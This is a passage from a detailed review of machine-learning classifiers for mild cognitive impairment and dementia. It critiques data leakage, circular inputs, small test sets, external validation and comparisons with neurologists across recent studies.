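Nicolae and Mocanu used contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar numerical codes to a person's scan and to a table of that person's brain volumes or cognitive scores. They then removed the table and tested how well the image part could tell MCI from normal cognition. The version trained with brain volumes classified 31 of 42 scans correctly (73.8%), while the version trained with cognitive scores classified 22 correctly (52.4%), barely better than guessing. A plausible reason is that the cognitive scores almost revealed the label, so learning to read the scan added little during training. The difference is only nine scans in a single run, and Nicolae and Mocanu call it suggestive.

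### How a network can recognise people instead of disease

Data leakage means that information about the test cases reaches the model during training. In brain imaging it usually happens when developers divide their data by image and not by person:

1. An MRI scan is three-dimensional. The developer cuts it into flat images called slices, say ten per person, and labels every slice with that person's diagnosis.
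2. The developer shuffles all the slices and puts 80% in the training set and 20% in the test set. For any test slice, the chance that all nine of the person's other slices also missed the training set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million.
3. The network therefore trains on slices taken a few millimetres from the test slices. They show the same skull, the same folds and the same fluid-filled spaces. To fit the training labels, it only has to learn which head goes with which diagnosis.
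4. In the test it meets the same heads again and returns the diagnoses it has stored. A new patient's head matches nothing in the training set, so this kind of learning is useless in a clinic.

Leakage can hide the difficulty of classifying MCI in particular. A network that recognises individual people from their scans can recognise someone with MCI as easily as anyone else, so there is no reason to expect it to do worst on MCI.

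The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Yagis and colleagues, described in *Neuro-Duo-MIL* (Islam, Sumayya and colleagues, 2026). When slices from the same people were in both the training and test sets, networks could reach high accuracy even with randomised labels. Random labels contain no medical information, so the networks must have recognised the people. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026), a paper on a similar problem in eye images, reports that the same team found that splitting by slice inflated accuracy by 29% to 55% across four datasets. It also cites a survey in which more than half of the studies that applied neural networks to Alzheimer's MRI may have had leakage.

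*3D MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification Using Multi-Modal 3D CNN* (2026) compares two ways of dividing MRI slices from Kaggle, a website where people share datasets, into training and test sets. Accuracy was 99.19% when the slices were divided at random and 79.25% when each person's slices were kept in one set. Even the lower figure may overstate how well the network detects dementia, because most people in the dataset had none and they were the easiest to classify. Heat maps showed that the borders and background of the images influenced the network more than any brain structure associated with Alzheimer's.

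Near-perfect scores are common on another Kaggle collection, which has four classes: no dementia, very mild, mild and moderate. *EigenGradCAM with AugSmooth* (Azam, Ashraf and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier results of 99.6%, 99.92% and 99.95%, and reports 97.2% for its own network. It contrasts the earlier scores with the 63% balanced accuracy of a study that split its data by patient. That study used different scans, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

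Azam and colleagues describe their data by number of images, not people. A developer who doesn't know which person each image comes from can't keep the same person's images from appearing in both the training and test sets. Their test set has only 12 images of moderate dementia, so one mistake would change recall for that class by about eight percentage points. For training, they generated artificial images until each class had 2,560, which balances the classes but adds no new patients.

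### A comparison of ten networks

*A comparison of CNN architectures for Alzheimer's disease detection* (Zuniga, Orozco-Rosas and Picos, 2026) tested ten image networks on slices from OASIS, again with four classes. Accuracy ranged from 88.2% to 95.3%. Depending on the network, 51% to 79% of the errors were confusions between no dementia and very mild dementia. For the best network, VGG16, these confusions made up 22 of its 28 errors. Zuniga and colleagues attribute them to how similar the two groups' brains look, which would fit the severity model well.

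However, they also acknowledge that they split the data by slice, and the number of images in each class suggests another explanation. All four totals are multiples of 61, as they would be if every scan contributed 61 slices. This lets us work out how many scans each class had and how many training images came from each scan, assuming a random draw.

| Class | Images | Implied scans | Training images per scan | Recall, VGG16 |
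|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dementia | 67,222 | 1,102 | 0.7 | 88.0% |
| Very mild | 13,725 | 225 | 3.6 | 94.7% |
| Mild | 5,002 | 82 | 9.8 | 98.7% |
| Moderate | 488 | 8 | 12.5 | 100% |

Recall is higher for classes with more training images per scan. The perfect result for moderate dementia comes from about eight scans, and perhaps only two or three people, since the collection averages more than three scans per person. The network had already trained on about a dozen slices from each of those scans. Recall also rises with severity, so real differences between the brains could also explain the pattern. But the networks most often confused the two classes with the least leakage, so the concentration of errors between them is weak evidence that the classes genuinely overlap.

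Zuniga and colleagues argue that their ranking of the networks is still valid because all ten used the same split. This is doubtful, because a test with leakage favours the network that best memorises individual heads, and a different network might be better at detecting disease.

### Splitting by scan is not enough

Bricaud and Masala (2026), in *Multi-Architecture Deep Learning for Early Alzheimer's Detection in MRI*, split their data more carefully, keeping all the slices from each scan in the same set. They compared 15 networks on ADNI scans, and the best classified 91.07% of 627 test scans correctly. But the study's 3,134 scans came from only 639 people, who were scanned repeatedly over three years, and one person's scans could end up in different sets. About 64% of the scans were in the training set. If someone had five scans and one was in the test set, there was about a 98% chance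 that the network had trained on at least one of the other four.

Bricaud and Masala acknowledge this problem but give two unconvincing reasons to think it is limited. The first is that they had aligned every brain to a standard template, which they say removes individual anatomy. But the alignment they used shifts, rotates and stretches the whole brain, and leaves the individual pattern of folds largely intact. The second is that the errors were mostly between adjacent classes, as one would expect if the network were detecting real disease. But a network that had memorised people's diagnoses from other visits would produce the same pattern, because it would go wrong mainly when a diagnosis had changed, usually to an adjacent class.

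The choice of slices may be a more serious problem. To balance the classes, the study took 11 slices from each normal scan, 7 from each MCI scan and 18 from each dementia scan, at 2-millimetre steps around the same central level. The MCI slices therefore reach 6 millimetres above and below the centre, the normal slices 10 and the dementia slices 18. Eight of the 18 slices from every dementia scan lie at levels where the other classes have no images.

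The test slices followed the same pattern, so the diagnosis partly determined which images the networks were given. A rule based only on the height of each slice could label about 62% of the test slices correctly. It is unknown whether the networks relied on slice height. Bricaud and Masala discuss the unequal number of slices only as a reason some classes had more chances of a confident prediction. In a clinic, nobody could choose slices this way, because doing so requires already knowing the diagnosis.

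Their paper also states that all three leading networks were most accurate for MCI when they classified single slices, but its own counts contradict this. Recall was higher for dementia than for MCI in all three, and one network had its lowest recall for MCI. For whole scans, one network did have its highest recall for MCI, at 92.6% against 76% for each of the other classes. However, it classified 361 scans as MCI when only 325 had that label, so its higher MCI recall came partly from overusing the label, which lowered recall for the other two classes.

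MCI was also the largest class in that test, with just over half of the scans. In the severity model, a class that large gains recall at the expense of the other two. A study can therefore report MCI as its best class even without leakage or circular features, because ADNI's early phase recruited so many people with MCI.

### Small test sets

If a classifier gets a share p of n test cases right, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For Nicolae and Mocanu's scan-only result, 58.7% of 63 scans, this is about 12 percentage points either way. The margin is wider for a single class. Their classifier identified 19 of the 21 MCI scans correctly, a recall of 90%, but the true recall could plausibly be from 71% to 97%.

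Chance lowers scores as often as it raises them, so small tests produce a literature full of high figures only when combined with selection of the best results. Suppose ten teams each test a classifier with a true accuracy of 80% on a different set of 63 scans. The best of the ten results will average about 88%, and it is the one most likely to appear in a headline or a comparison table. The same happens within a study when developers try many versions and report the one that did best on the test set.

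To measure an MCI recall of around 60% to within five percentage points, a study needs about 370 people with MCI in the test set. About 90 would give a margin of ten points. None of the 2026 studies that trained image networks on one group of people and tested them on another had that many.

### What remains of the high figures

Neuro-Duo-MIL is the most interesting of the high results because Islam and colleagues split their data by person and used only one scan per person. They trained the model on ADNI scans and clinical data and tested it on 127 people. It classified 120 correctly (94.5%), including 59 of the 62 with MCI, the highest recall of any class. The margin of error is only about four points, so the small test size can't explain the result, and neither can slices from the same person appearing in both the training and test sets.

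The inputs probably can. Besides the scan, the model received 12 clinical features:

- age, sex, education and APOE;
- the CDR sum of boxes and the MMSE;
- two versions of the ADAS cognitive test;
- four scores from a word-list memory test.

Using the CDR sum of boxes and the MMSE as inputs is circular because ADNI's entry rules already use the CDR and the MMSE to assign participants to diagnostic groups. The ADAS and word-list scores are not part of those rules, so using them is more defensible, though clinicians may have seen them when making the diagnosis. Islam and colleagues report no test without the clinical inputs, so it is unknown how much the scan contributes to the accuracy.

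When 13 other image networks were tried in place of the study's own, the best reached 86.19%. This could mean that the images matter a great deal, but 86.19% does not correspond to a whole number of people out of 127, so the comparison may not have used the same single test. Removing just the CDR and the MMSE would be an easy and informative experiment. If accuracy stayed above 90% without them, that would be strong evidence that the classes overlap less than other studies suggest.

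Until someone runs that experiment, none of these accuracies above 90% shows that a classifier can place new people in the three classes that well. Results without circular features or shared patients are much lower. Nicolae and Mocanu's network reached 58.7% from scans and 73.0% with brain volumes, and Xu and Costen's blood-marker model had a balanced accuracy of 57.5%. These results are close to those of the hidden tests. Even without any clinical scale, blood markers and background data separated normal cognition from dementia well, with an AUC of 0.92.

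When reading a paper that reports a very high accuracy, it helps to check the following:

- Do the inputs include the CDR, the MMSE or another score that clinicians used for the diagnosis? If so, look for a result without it.
- Did the developers split the data by person? Splitting by image or by scan can leave the same people on both sides.
- Did they select slices by diagnosis, or create altered copies of images before the split?
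- How many people with MCI were in the test set, and what share of the whole were they?
- What were the recall and precision for MCI? High recall with low precision may only mean that the model used the MCI label freely.
- Did the "external" test use people from a different study?

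## Performance on new groups of patients and against clinicians

External validation tests a finished model on people from a different study, clinic or population. The new patients may be younger or less severely ill than those in the training data, and different staff scanned and diagnosed them.

Classifiers that only separate Alzheimer's dementia from normal cognition can still perform well on new groups of patients. In *Cross-cohort generalizability of deep and conventional machine learning for MRI-based diagnosis*, Bron, Klein and colleagues (2021) trained two kinds of classifier on ADNI scans and tested them on patients of Dutch memory clinics. The AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.90 for one and from 0.93 to 0.88 for the other. When the same classifiers predicted which people with MCI would develop dementia, the AUC was about 0.75 in ADNI and fell to 0.67 and 0.70 in the Dutch patients. Neither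 classifier had an MCI class, so a three-class tool needs to be tested separately.

### From NACC to OASIS

An early and unusually complete test of this kind is by Qiu, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal deep learning for Alzheimer’s disease dementia assessment*. Their "fusion model" works in three steps:

1. A neural network reads an MRI scan and places the person on a scale from 0 (normal) through 1 (MCI) to 2 (dementia).
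2. A second program revises this score using the person's age, sex, medical history, cognitive tests and ratings of daily function.
3. Two cut-offs divide the scale into three classes. For people in the dementia class, a separate score estimates whether the cause is Alzheimer's.

Qiu and colleagues' model is similar in design to the severity model, with one score and two cutoffs. They trained it on NACC data, then tested it on held-back NACC participants and on OASIS. Both collections use the same standard forms, so OASIS was an easier test than data from an ordinary clinic would be.

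| | NACC | OASIS |
|---|---|---|
| People with MCI in the dataset | 1,175 of 4,822 | 27 of 666 |
| AUC, normal against the rest | 0.945 | 0.959 |
| AUC, dementia against the rest | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Recall, normal | 89.3% | 80.7% |
| Recall, MCI | 56.9% | 52.6% |
| Recall, dementia | 85.1% | 67.8% |
| Specificity, MCI | 88.7% | 77.5% |
| F1, MCI | 0.59 | 0.16 |

High AUCs are compatible with low MCI recall because each AUC measures separation at only one border, and a person with MCI has to fall on the right side of both to be classified correctly. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve of the same width, the two NACC AUCs imply that normal cognition and MCI are about 1.8 standard deviations apart, and MCI and dementia about 2.0. With NACC's class sizes, the borders that maximise overall accuracy would then give a recall of 91% for normal cognition, 52% for MCI and 83% for dementia.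 The observed recalls are within five percentage points of these.

The F1 score of 0.16 on OASIS reflects very low precision, which we can work out from the table. With a recall of 52.6%, the model found about 14 of the 27 people with MCI. With a specificity of 77.5%, it also wrongly labelled 22.5% of the other 639 people, or about 144, as having MCI. Only 14 of the 158 people it labelled MCI had that diagnosis, a precision of 9%.

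The same calculation gives a precision of 62% for NACC. Precision is lower in OASIS mostly because a smaller share of its people have MCI. With that share but NACC's recall and specificity, precision would be about 18%, and the lower specificity in OASIS then halves it.

The model ranked people in OASIS as well as it had in NACC, but its cut-offs no longer separated the groups as well. People with Alzheimer's dementia were less severely ill in OASIS, with an average MMSE score of 23.8 compared with 20.5, so more of them fell below the upper cut-off. Judging from the published rates, roughly 80 of the 144 people wrongly labelled as having MCI were normal and 65 had dementia. Resetting the two cut-offs on a sample of local patients might have recovered much of the lost accuracy.

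It is less clear how well recognition of MCI carried over. With 27 people, the margin of error for recall is about 19 percentage points, so the similar figures of 57% and 53% are weak evidence that recall held steady. The OASIS group was also very mildly impaired, scoring only 0.8 MMSE points below the normal group, compared with 2.2 points in NACC.

The scan added little to these results. Without it, the two AUCs on NACC were 0.936 and 0.962; with the scan alone, they were 0.844 and 0.869. The MMSE had the most influence on the three-class decision. NACC's clinicians review test results when they make a diagnosis, so the diagnoses the model had to predict were partly based on its own inputs. Even so, MCI recall was below 60%.

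### Five methods trained on ADNI

A more recent study, *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues, 2026), left out cognitive scores. The researchers built NITROGEN, a neural network that can work with incomplete records, and compared it with another neural network and three methods based on decision trees. All five received the thickness of the cortex in many brain regions, age, sex, education, APOE and, where available, spinal-fluid measurements of amyloid and tau.

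The researchers trained each method on ADNI, making sure that no person's scans appeared in both the training and test sets. They then applied each method unchanged to OASIS-3 and to AIBL, an Australian study that recruits in a similar way to ADNI. The table gives the range of AUCs across the five methods.

| Test data | Scans with MCI | CN | MCI | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI, new people | 707 of 1,593 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.55–0.65 | 0.83–0.86 |
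| AIBL | 184 of 1,286 | 0.72–0.76 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.88–0.91 |
| OASIS-3 | 49 of 2,675 | 0.65–0.69 | 0.36–0.44 | 0.66–0.74 |

MCI had the lowest AUC for every method on every dataset. The methods could fit the MCI class, since two of those based on decision trees classified every training scan correctly. But what they learned about MCI mostly did not generalise to new people.

On AIBL, NITROGEN labelled 72% of the MCI scans as MCI, but it also gave that label to 69% of all the other scans. About 15% of the scans it labelled MCI came from people with that diagnosis, compared with the 14% expected from picking scans at random. Nearly half of the ADNI training scans were from people with MCI, which probably made all five methods more likely to overuse the label.

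The OASIS-3 AUCs are below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. An AUC of 0.4 means that a randomly chosen MCI scan gets a higher MCI score than a randomly chosen non-MCI scan only 40% of the time, so the ranking is partly backwards. Reversing the scores would raise the AUC to 0.6, but a developer would know to do this only after seeing the diagnoses.

Chance could account for some of these results. With 49 MCI scans, the margin of error is at least 0.07 either way, and wider if some scans came from the same people. So 0.44 is compatible with 0.5, but 0.36 probably isn't. The five methods were also tested on the same 49 scans, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

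A shift in the scores could reverse the ranking. Suppose a difference in scanners or image processing makes every OASIS-3 scan look more severe by exactly the distance between neighbouring classes. People with normal cognition then get scores typical of MCI, and people with MCI get scores typical of dementia. In the severity model with d = 1 and OASIS-3's class sizes, the AUC for MCI falls to 0.42. With borders suited to ADNI's class sizes, recall for normal cognition falls to 18%.

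The five methods did recognise only 9% to 22% of the normal scans in OASIS-3. But the same shift should have made dementia easy to detect, with a recall of about 78%, and the methods reached only 17% to 61%, so something else must have contributed. One possible cause is the lack of spinal-fluid data in OASIS-3, which could have pulled predictions towards MCI, the most common class in the training data.

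Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues argue that the task itself is difficult, because all five of their methods performed poorly on it. This conclusion is a little too strong, since the five methods shared the same inputs and training data. Qiu and colleagues' scan-only network, trained on NACC, separated cognitively normal people from the rest in OASIS with an AUC of 0.846, while the five ADNI-trained methods reached at most 0.69. The two studies selected different OASIS scans, but the gap suggests that the scans contain information that the ADNI-trained methods missed. The poor MCI results within ADNI are better evidence of a general limit, because the test scans there resembled the training scans.

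### A test in a community study

Tests on community samples are especially relevant to screening, and *AI-based differential diagnosis of dementia etiologies on multimodal data* (Xue, Kowshik and colleagues, 2024) includes one. Its model, from the same Boston group as the fusion model, sorts people into the three classes and estimates the contribution of ten possible causes of dementia. The researchers used data from 51,269 people in nine studies and kept two, ADNI and the Framingham Heart Study, only for testing. The Framingham study, which is the community sample, has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948.

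The AUC, averaged over the three classes and weighted by class size, was 0.91 on ADNI and 0.68 on Framingham. The model's estimated probability of dementia was clearly higher for Framingham participants with dementia than for the others, but it again did not reliably separate those with normal cognition from those with milder impairment.

But the Framingham records lacked 94% of the inputs available in NACC, compared with 69% for ADNI. Xue and colleagues attribute the failure to the limited inputs, the community setting and how Framingham's panel makes diagnoses. The first two would often occur together in screening, because people who have not yet seen a specialist rarely have full test results.

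### Patients whom several models misclassify

Combining models should help if they make mistakes on different patients. If three models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote would be wrong about 10% of the time. If all three fail on the same patients, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time.

*How Well Can AI-Based CAD Models Identify Alzheimer's Disease?*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a 2026 study by Kun Zhao and colleagues in Beijing. They trained several models to tell Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition on MRI scans and looked for people whom the models consistently misclassified. The models classified 223 of the 1,391 people with Alzheimer's as healthy.

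These 223 people had very little brain shrinkage and higher MMSE scores than the patients the models recognised, but their levels of amyloid and tau were similar. Zhao interprets this as resilience, meaning their brains had withstood the disease unusually well. Ilya Nasrallah, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania who wrote a commentary on the study, thinks the models make similar errors because they rely on similar features of the scan.

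The study had no MCI class, so it cannot show whether different models misclassify the same people with MCI. It found that scan-based models fail when the brain looks healthier than the diagnosis implies. This should be at least as common in MCI, because the brain has usually shrunk less than in dementia. If so, combining the votes of several MRI models would do little to improve the classification of MCI, but adding a different kind of measurement might.

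These patients' cognitive scores may also explain some of the 223 errors. Zhao reports that some of them scored better than people with MCI, and even than some healthy controls. Amyloid and tau are evidence of Alzheimer's pathology, not of dementia, so some of these patients might belong in the MCI or normal class of a three-class dataset. A model that put them there would be right about severity.

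### Neurologists on the same cases

Qiu and colleagues also gave 17 neurologists 100 NACC cases, 25 from each of four groups: normal cognition, MCI, Alzheimer's dementia and dementia from other causes. Like the model, the neurologists received MRI scans, medical histories, cognitive test results and ratings of daily function.

| | Four-way accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologists, average | 56.5% | 52.9–60.1% |
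| Fusion model | 55.8% | 48.2–63.4% |
| Model without the scan | 54.4% | 51.7–57.1% |
| Model with only the scan | 41.2% | 38.0–44.4% |

On the main NACC test, the fusion model sorted people into the four groups with 77.7% accuracy, but more than half of the people in NACC had normal cognition, which is easy to recognise. Its average recall over the four groups was 60.2%, compared with 25% for guessing, and was close to its result on the 100 evenly divided cases.

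Four-way accuracy combines errors about severity with errors about cause. On the main test, the model identified only 19% of the non-Alzheimer's dementias as having another cause. If it did about as badly here, about 20 of its 44 errors were on the 25 people with non-Alzheimer's dementias. The equal totals therefore don't show that the model and the neurologists were equally good at recognising MCI.

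The neurologists also disagreed with one another about both boundaries of MCI. The average kappa between pairs was 0.60 both for whether a person was normal and for whether a person had dementia. If each neurologist used the labels about as often as they occurred, two of them would disagree about whether a person was normal in roughly 15% of cases and about whether a person had dementia in roughly 20%.

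Matching the average neurologist is therefore a modest achievement. A panel that votes usually does better than its average member, because individual errors partly cancel out, and Qiu and colleagues suggest comparing the model with teams that reach a joint diagnosis. The neurologists were also at a disadvantage because they only read files, while the centres' clinicians had met the patients. The model had been trained on thousands of diagnoses made at those same centres, so it could learn the diagnostic habits of their clinicians, which the neurologists did not necessarily share.

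The result makes it less likely that the software is the main problem, because trained specialists with the same information were wrong about as often when judged by the same reference labels. Either the records leave out something the original clinicians relied on, or the labels are inconsistent, and a better model could not fully correct for either.

### How neurologists place the borders

Xue and colleagues asked 12 neurologists to rate 100 NACC cases, including 15 people with normal cognition and 15 with MCI. The neurologists gave each possible diagnosis a confidence score from 0 to 100. They agreed well about who was normal and who had dementia, but only modestly about MCI.

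Several of the clinicians described how they worked, which helps to explain the disagreement. One used explicit thresholds. This clinician usually took an FAQ score of 9 or more to mean dementia, and a score of 4 to 8 to fit MCI if the cognitive tests also showed decline. To be classed as normal, a person could have no test score one standard deviation or more below average. MCI required one score at least 1.5 standard deviations below average, or two scores in the same area at least 1.0 below. Another clinician started by counting abnormal tests. A third weighed test results, daily function and medical history together in borderline cases and allowed for movement problems, which can make a person with Parkinson's disease look less independent.

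These are all defensible ways to apply the criteria, but they can give different answers. A person with an FAQ score of 7 could have MCI under the first neurologist's rule, while researchers who treat 6 as significant impairment might consider dementia. The first neurologist allowed for such cases by splitting the confidence score, for example 80 for MCI and 20 for dementia, but a single reference label doesn't record that uncertainty.

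### The reported gain from AI assistance

In the best-known result from the study by Xue and colleagues, averaging each neurologist's confidence score with the model's probability raised the neurologists' AUC by 26%. The researchers called this an AI-augmented assessment, but they calculated the averages afterwards, and no neurologist saw the model's output.

Averaging two imperfect scores usually ranks patients more accurately, whoever produced the scores. If two raters each have an AUC of 0.76 and their errors are independent, the average of their scores has an AUC of 0.84. Pairing each neurologist with a second neurologist would have shown how much of the gain was due to the AI.

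The 26% is also a relative increase averaged over all 13 diagnostic categories. The largest gains, 73% and 72%, were for prion disease and traumatic brain injury, rare causes on which the neurologists agreed poorly. A doctor who gives most patients a confidence score of 0 for a rare disease cannot rank those patients, so adding almost any informative number to the scores will separate them. The figure is weak evidence about MCI and does not measure how neurologists would respond to the model's advice, which they might ignore or trust too much.

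### Other comparisons with doctors

Few studies have compared AI with clinicians. *Artificial intelligence for early diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment* (Byeon, 2026) reviewed 71 studies with reported accuracies from 62% to 100%, most of which did not test on outside data. Byeon counted only eight that compared AI with physicians, and reported that AI generally did as well or better. His table of these comparisons has seven entries. Two of them used clinicians' staging or standard test scores as the reference for the AI, so they did not test AI against clinicians. Another is the averaging exercise by Xue and colleagues.

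In the comparison most relevant to MCI, Araujo and colleagues tested a neural network whose inputs included MMSE and FAQ scores against two family doctors, a neurologist and a geriatrician. The network had a sensitivity of 90.0% and a specificity of 84.8% for MCI, while the doctors together had 46.7% and 91.3%. The doctors diagnosed MCI less often, but that doesn't fully explain their lower sensitivity, because the sum of sensitivity and specificity was also much higher for the network. However, the percentages are consistent with a test on only 30 people with MCI and 46 controls. The network would also have had an unfair advantage if the clinicians who made the reference diagnoses had used the same scales.

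In another study, GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, screened language samples from 174 people for MCI. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 41–49% for three junior neurologists. The neurologists did no better than a coin toss, probably because they don't ordinarily diagnose MCI from a language sample alone. GPT-4's higher score is therefore weak evidence that it would outperform them in a clinic.

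A third study compared a classifier with two neuroradiologists who read the same MRI scans. The classifier scored 90.5%, and the doctors scored 57.5% and 70.0%. But the study's title is about diagnosing Alzheimer's disease and predicting the progression of MCI, so the result probably doesn't show how well the classifier tells MCI from normal ageing. Byeon did not formally assess the studies' risk of bias and concludes that the evidence is too limited for general claims. That caution is justified, and there is very little evidence that AI matches or exceeds doctors at diagnosing MCI.

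### Education, language and ethnicity

People with little schooling can score low without having declined, so a diagnosis of MCI can depend on which norm, or healthy average, clinicians compare the score with. Two of the neurologists in the study by Xue and colleagues checked each person's education and whether the tests were in their first language. One of them was particularly cautious about the scores of people who had very little schooling or a different first language. A classifier makes such an allowance only if it has learned to do so from its training data.

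The severity model, with d = 1.5 and equal classes, shows how much a wrong norm could matter. If one group scores half a standard deviation worse than everyone else for reasons unrelated to brain disease, the classifier labels 40% of the normal people in that group as impaired, instead of 23%. Recall in the group falls from 55% to 49% for MCI and rises from 77% to 89% for dementia. The AUC for normal cognition within the group does not change, because all its members' scores have shifted by the same amount.

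Xue and colleagues report consistent performance across age, gender and race, with an AUC above 0.88 in every subgroup. However, that figure pools the three classes, which could hide a poor result for MCI. The breakdown also omits education and first language, the two characteristics most likely to affect the test scores directly.

The training data make these questions hard to answer. Average education in the NACC data was 15.8 years for cognitively normal people, 15.2 for those with MCI and 14.5 for those with Alzheimer's dementia. A classifier can therefore learn to treat less schooling as a sign of impairment, whether the association reflects a real difference in risk or bias in the labels. Most participants had been to college, so the data include few healthy people with little schooling from whom a classifier could learn what is normal for that group.

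The main obstacle to comparing a classifier's performance across ethnic groups is small numbers. Of the 1,119 people with MCI in the ADNI data that Xue and colleagues used, 56 were Black and 17 were Asian. All the Framingham participants were White. A test set made from a fifth of the ADNI data would include about 11 Black people with MCI, and the margin of error for the classifier's recall in this group would be almost 30 percentage points. Even a test on all 56 would leave a margin of about 13 points, too wide to rule out a serious difference between groups.

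## Experiments that change the labels, the training or the form of the answer

Developers have tried to improve classifiers by changing the labels they learn from, their training, the form of their answers or the condition they predict. Each change also tests a possible cause of the confusion. For example, if a classifier recognises MCI better with new labels but the same inputs and model, the old labels caused some of the confusion.

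### New labels for the training data

In *Improved automatic speech-based cognitive assessment using neuropsychologically calibrated diagnostic labels*, Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on speech. In the United Kingdom, 720 people answered 14 spoken questions online and took web-based tests of memory, attention and planning. Software transcribed the recorded answers, and language models sorted the transcripts into the three classes. All but 36 participants came through volunteer websites, social media and similar routes and reported their own diagnoses, some of which were probably out of date or wrong.

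The most successful relabelling rule worked like this:

1. Take the average and standard deviation of the memory scores of the healthy participants.
2. Label a person healthy if their score is less than 1.5 standard deviations below that average, MCI if it is 1.5 to 2.5 below, and dementia if it is lower still.
3. If the person also has a MoCA score, use that instead: 26 or more is healthy, 18 to 25 is MCI, and 17 or less is dementia.

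The researchers trained classifiers on the old labels and on the new ones, then tested them on 150 other people, all with a diagnosis from a clinic. The new labels raised three-class F1 from 0.60 to 0.68. On PROCESS-2, a dataset the same group had released earlier, F1 rose from 0.51 to 0.60. Switching between three language models made less difference, although they have similar designs.

The test diagnoses stayed the same throughout, so the new labels did not make the test easier. They must have been closer to the clinic diagnoses than the self-reports were. It is less certain that they were closer to people's true condition, because most of the impaired people in the test also had a MoCA score. If their clinicians relied on that score, labels based on the MoCA would match the clinic's diagnosis even where both were wrong.

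Much of the gain seems to have come from the MoCA. Of the 115 training participants who had reported MCI or dementia, 91 had a MoCA score. Using it raised F1 by 0.094 on average, more than the average three-class gain of 0.069 from the best rule. The memory score alone may therefore have been no better than the self-reports. It did little to separate MCI from dementia, since people who reported MCI averaged 77.2 points and people who reported dementia averaged 78.8, while healthy people averaged 110.2.

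Relabelling also added 140 people without a confirmed diagnosis, which enlarged the training set by about a quarter, and it changed the class sizes. Either change could have contributed to the gain. But when Pahar and colleagues relabelled people by attention or planning scores, using cut-offs from another study, three-class F1 on PROCESS-2 fell by more than 0.1.

Better labels can't help much when the inputs contain little information about MCI. *Detection of mild cognitive impairment in a community‐dwelling population* applied MRI classifiers to 617 people with normal cognition and 48 with MCI. The AUC was 0.60 for a classifier trained on patients with Alzheimer's disease, 0.62 for one trained only on patients with mild Alzheimer's, and 0.61 for one trained on the community's own MCI labels. With 48 MCI cases, the margin of error is about 0.08, so these results don't show which classifier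 was best, but all three performed poorly.

### Training that uses the order of the classes

Neural networks usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct class. This measure ignores how the network spreads the remaining probability. Suppose a person is normal and two networks give these forecasts:

| | CN | MCI | Dementia | Cross-entropy | Ordinal loss |
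|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.92 | 1.02 |
| Network B | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.92 | 1.61 |

Network B makes the worse mistake because it leans towards dementia, but cross-entropy is −ln 0.4 for both networks because each gives the correct label, normal, a probability of 40%. An ordinal method replaces the three-way choice with two yes-or-no questions: is the person worse than normal, and is the person worse than MCI? Both correct answers here are no. Network A gives them probabilities of 40% and 90%, so its loss is −ln 0.4 − ln 0.9, or 1.02. Network B gives them 40% and 50%, for a loss of 1.61. Training therefore penalises mistaking normal ageing for dementia more than mistaking it for MCI.

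Shi, Wang and colleagues' *APLG-Net* (2026) added this ordinal loss, at half weight, to the usual cross-entropy. The network processes the whole brain together with close-up views of the hippocampus and neighbouring regions. They used one MRI scan from each of 1,200 ADNI participants and tested the network on 240 of them.

| | People in the test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN | 70 | 88.2% | 88.9% | 88.5% |
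| MCI | 110 | 86.1% | 85.1% | 85.6% |
| Dementia | 60 | 88.0% | 88.5% | 88.2% |

Without the ordinal loss, F1 for MCI fell four points to 81.6%, and accuracy fell from 87.1% to 85.5%. This looks like good evidence that ignoring the order of the classes was part of the problem. The network received no clinical scores, and nobody's scans appeared in both training and test data, so circular features and repeated scans can't explain the high accuracy.

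But the published figures for the version without ordinal loss are inconsistent. An accuracy of 85.5% means about 35 errors among 240 people. F1 for MCI could then be 81.6% only if the network missed about 33 of the 110 people with MCI and almost never labelled anyone else as MCI. Balanced accuracy would then be about 89%, but the reported figure is 84.4%. The accuracy gain also amounts to only about four people, all from ADNI. The four-point improvement needs to be repeated on other data before it can be treated as strong evidence.

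An ordinal loss could help modestly by letting a network learn a better severity score from the 840 scans Shi and colleagues had for training. In the severity-score model, it cannot raise the limit on accuracy set by the inputs, because the most accurate classifier already uses the order of the classes.

Another recent training method brought no clear gain. In *MINT*, Ahire, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained a speech classifier to imitate the internal codes of an MRI classifier, hoping it would pick up some of what scans reveal about MCI. On ADNI's newest phase, it performed about as well as ordinary speech classifiers. A classifier given both speech and the scan did perform better than one given the scan alone. This suggests that, at least for speech and MRI, adding information at the time of diagnosis helps more than changing how a classifier learns from the information it already has.

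### Class weights and artificial patients

Developers who want higher recall for MCI often give errors on that class more weight in training. Doubling the weight has the same effect on the borders between classes as doubling the number of MCI cases in the training data. In the severity model with d = 1.5 and equal classes, this moves each border of the MCI range outward by ln 2 / 1.5, or 0.46 standard deviations.

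| | Equal weights | MCI counts double |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, MCI | 55% | 77% |
| Recall, CN and dementia | 77% | 61% |
| Precision, MCI | 56% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 67% |

As with the Copenhagen team's two entries in CADDementia, MCI recall rises while the AUC stays the same.

Synthetic oversampling works in much the same way. The best-known method, SMOTE, takes two similar people from the small class and creates a new one with values between theirs. From two people with MCI who score 24 and 27 on the MMSE, it might create a third who scores 25.5. *Transformers and capsule networks vs classical ML on clinical data* used SMOTE and two other oversampling techniques to balance four ADNI stages. Because the synthetic patients are averages of real ones, they add no new evidence about where MCI ends and normal ageing begins. They can also cause data leakage if a developer creates them before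 splitting the data, since a training example may then be partly copied from someone in the test set.

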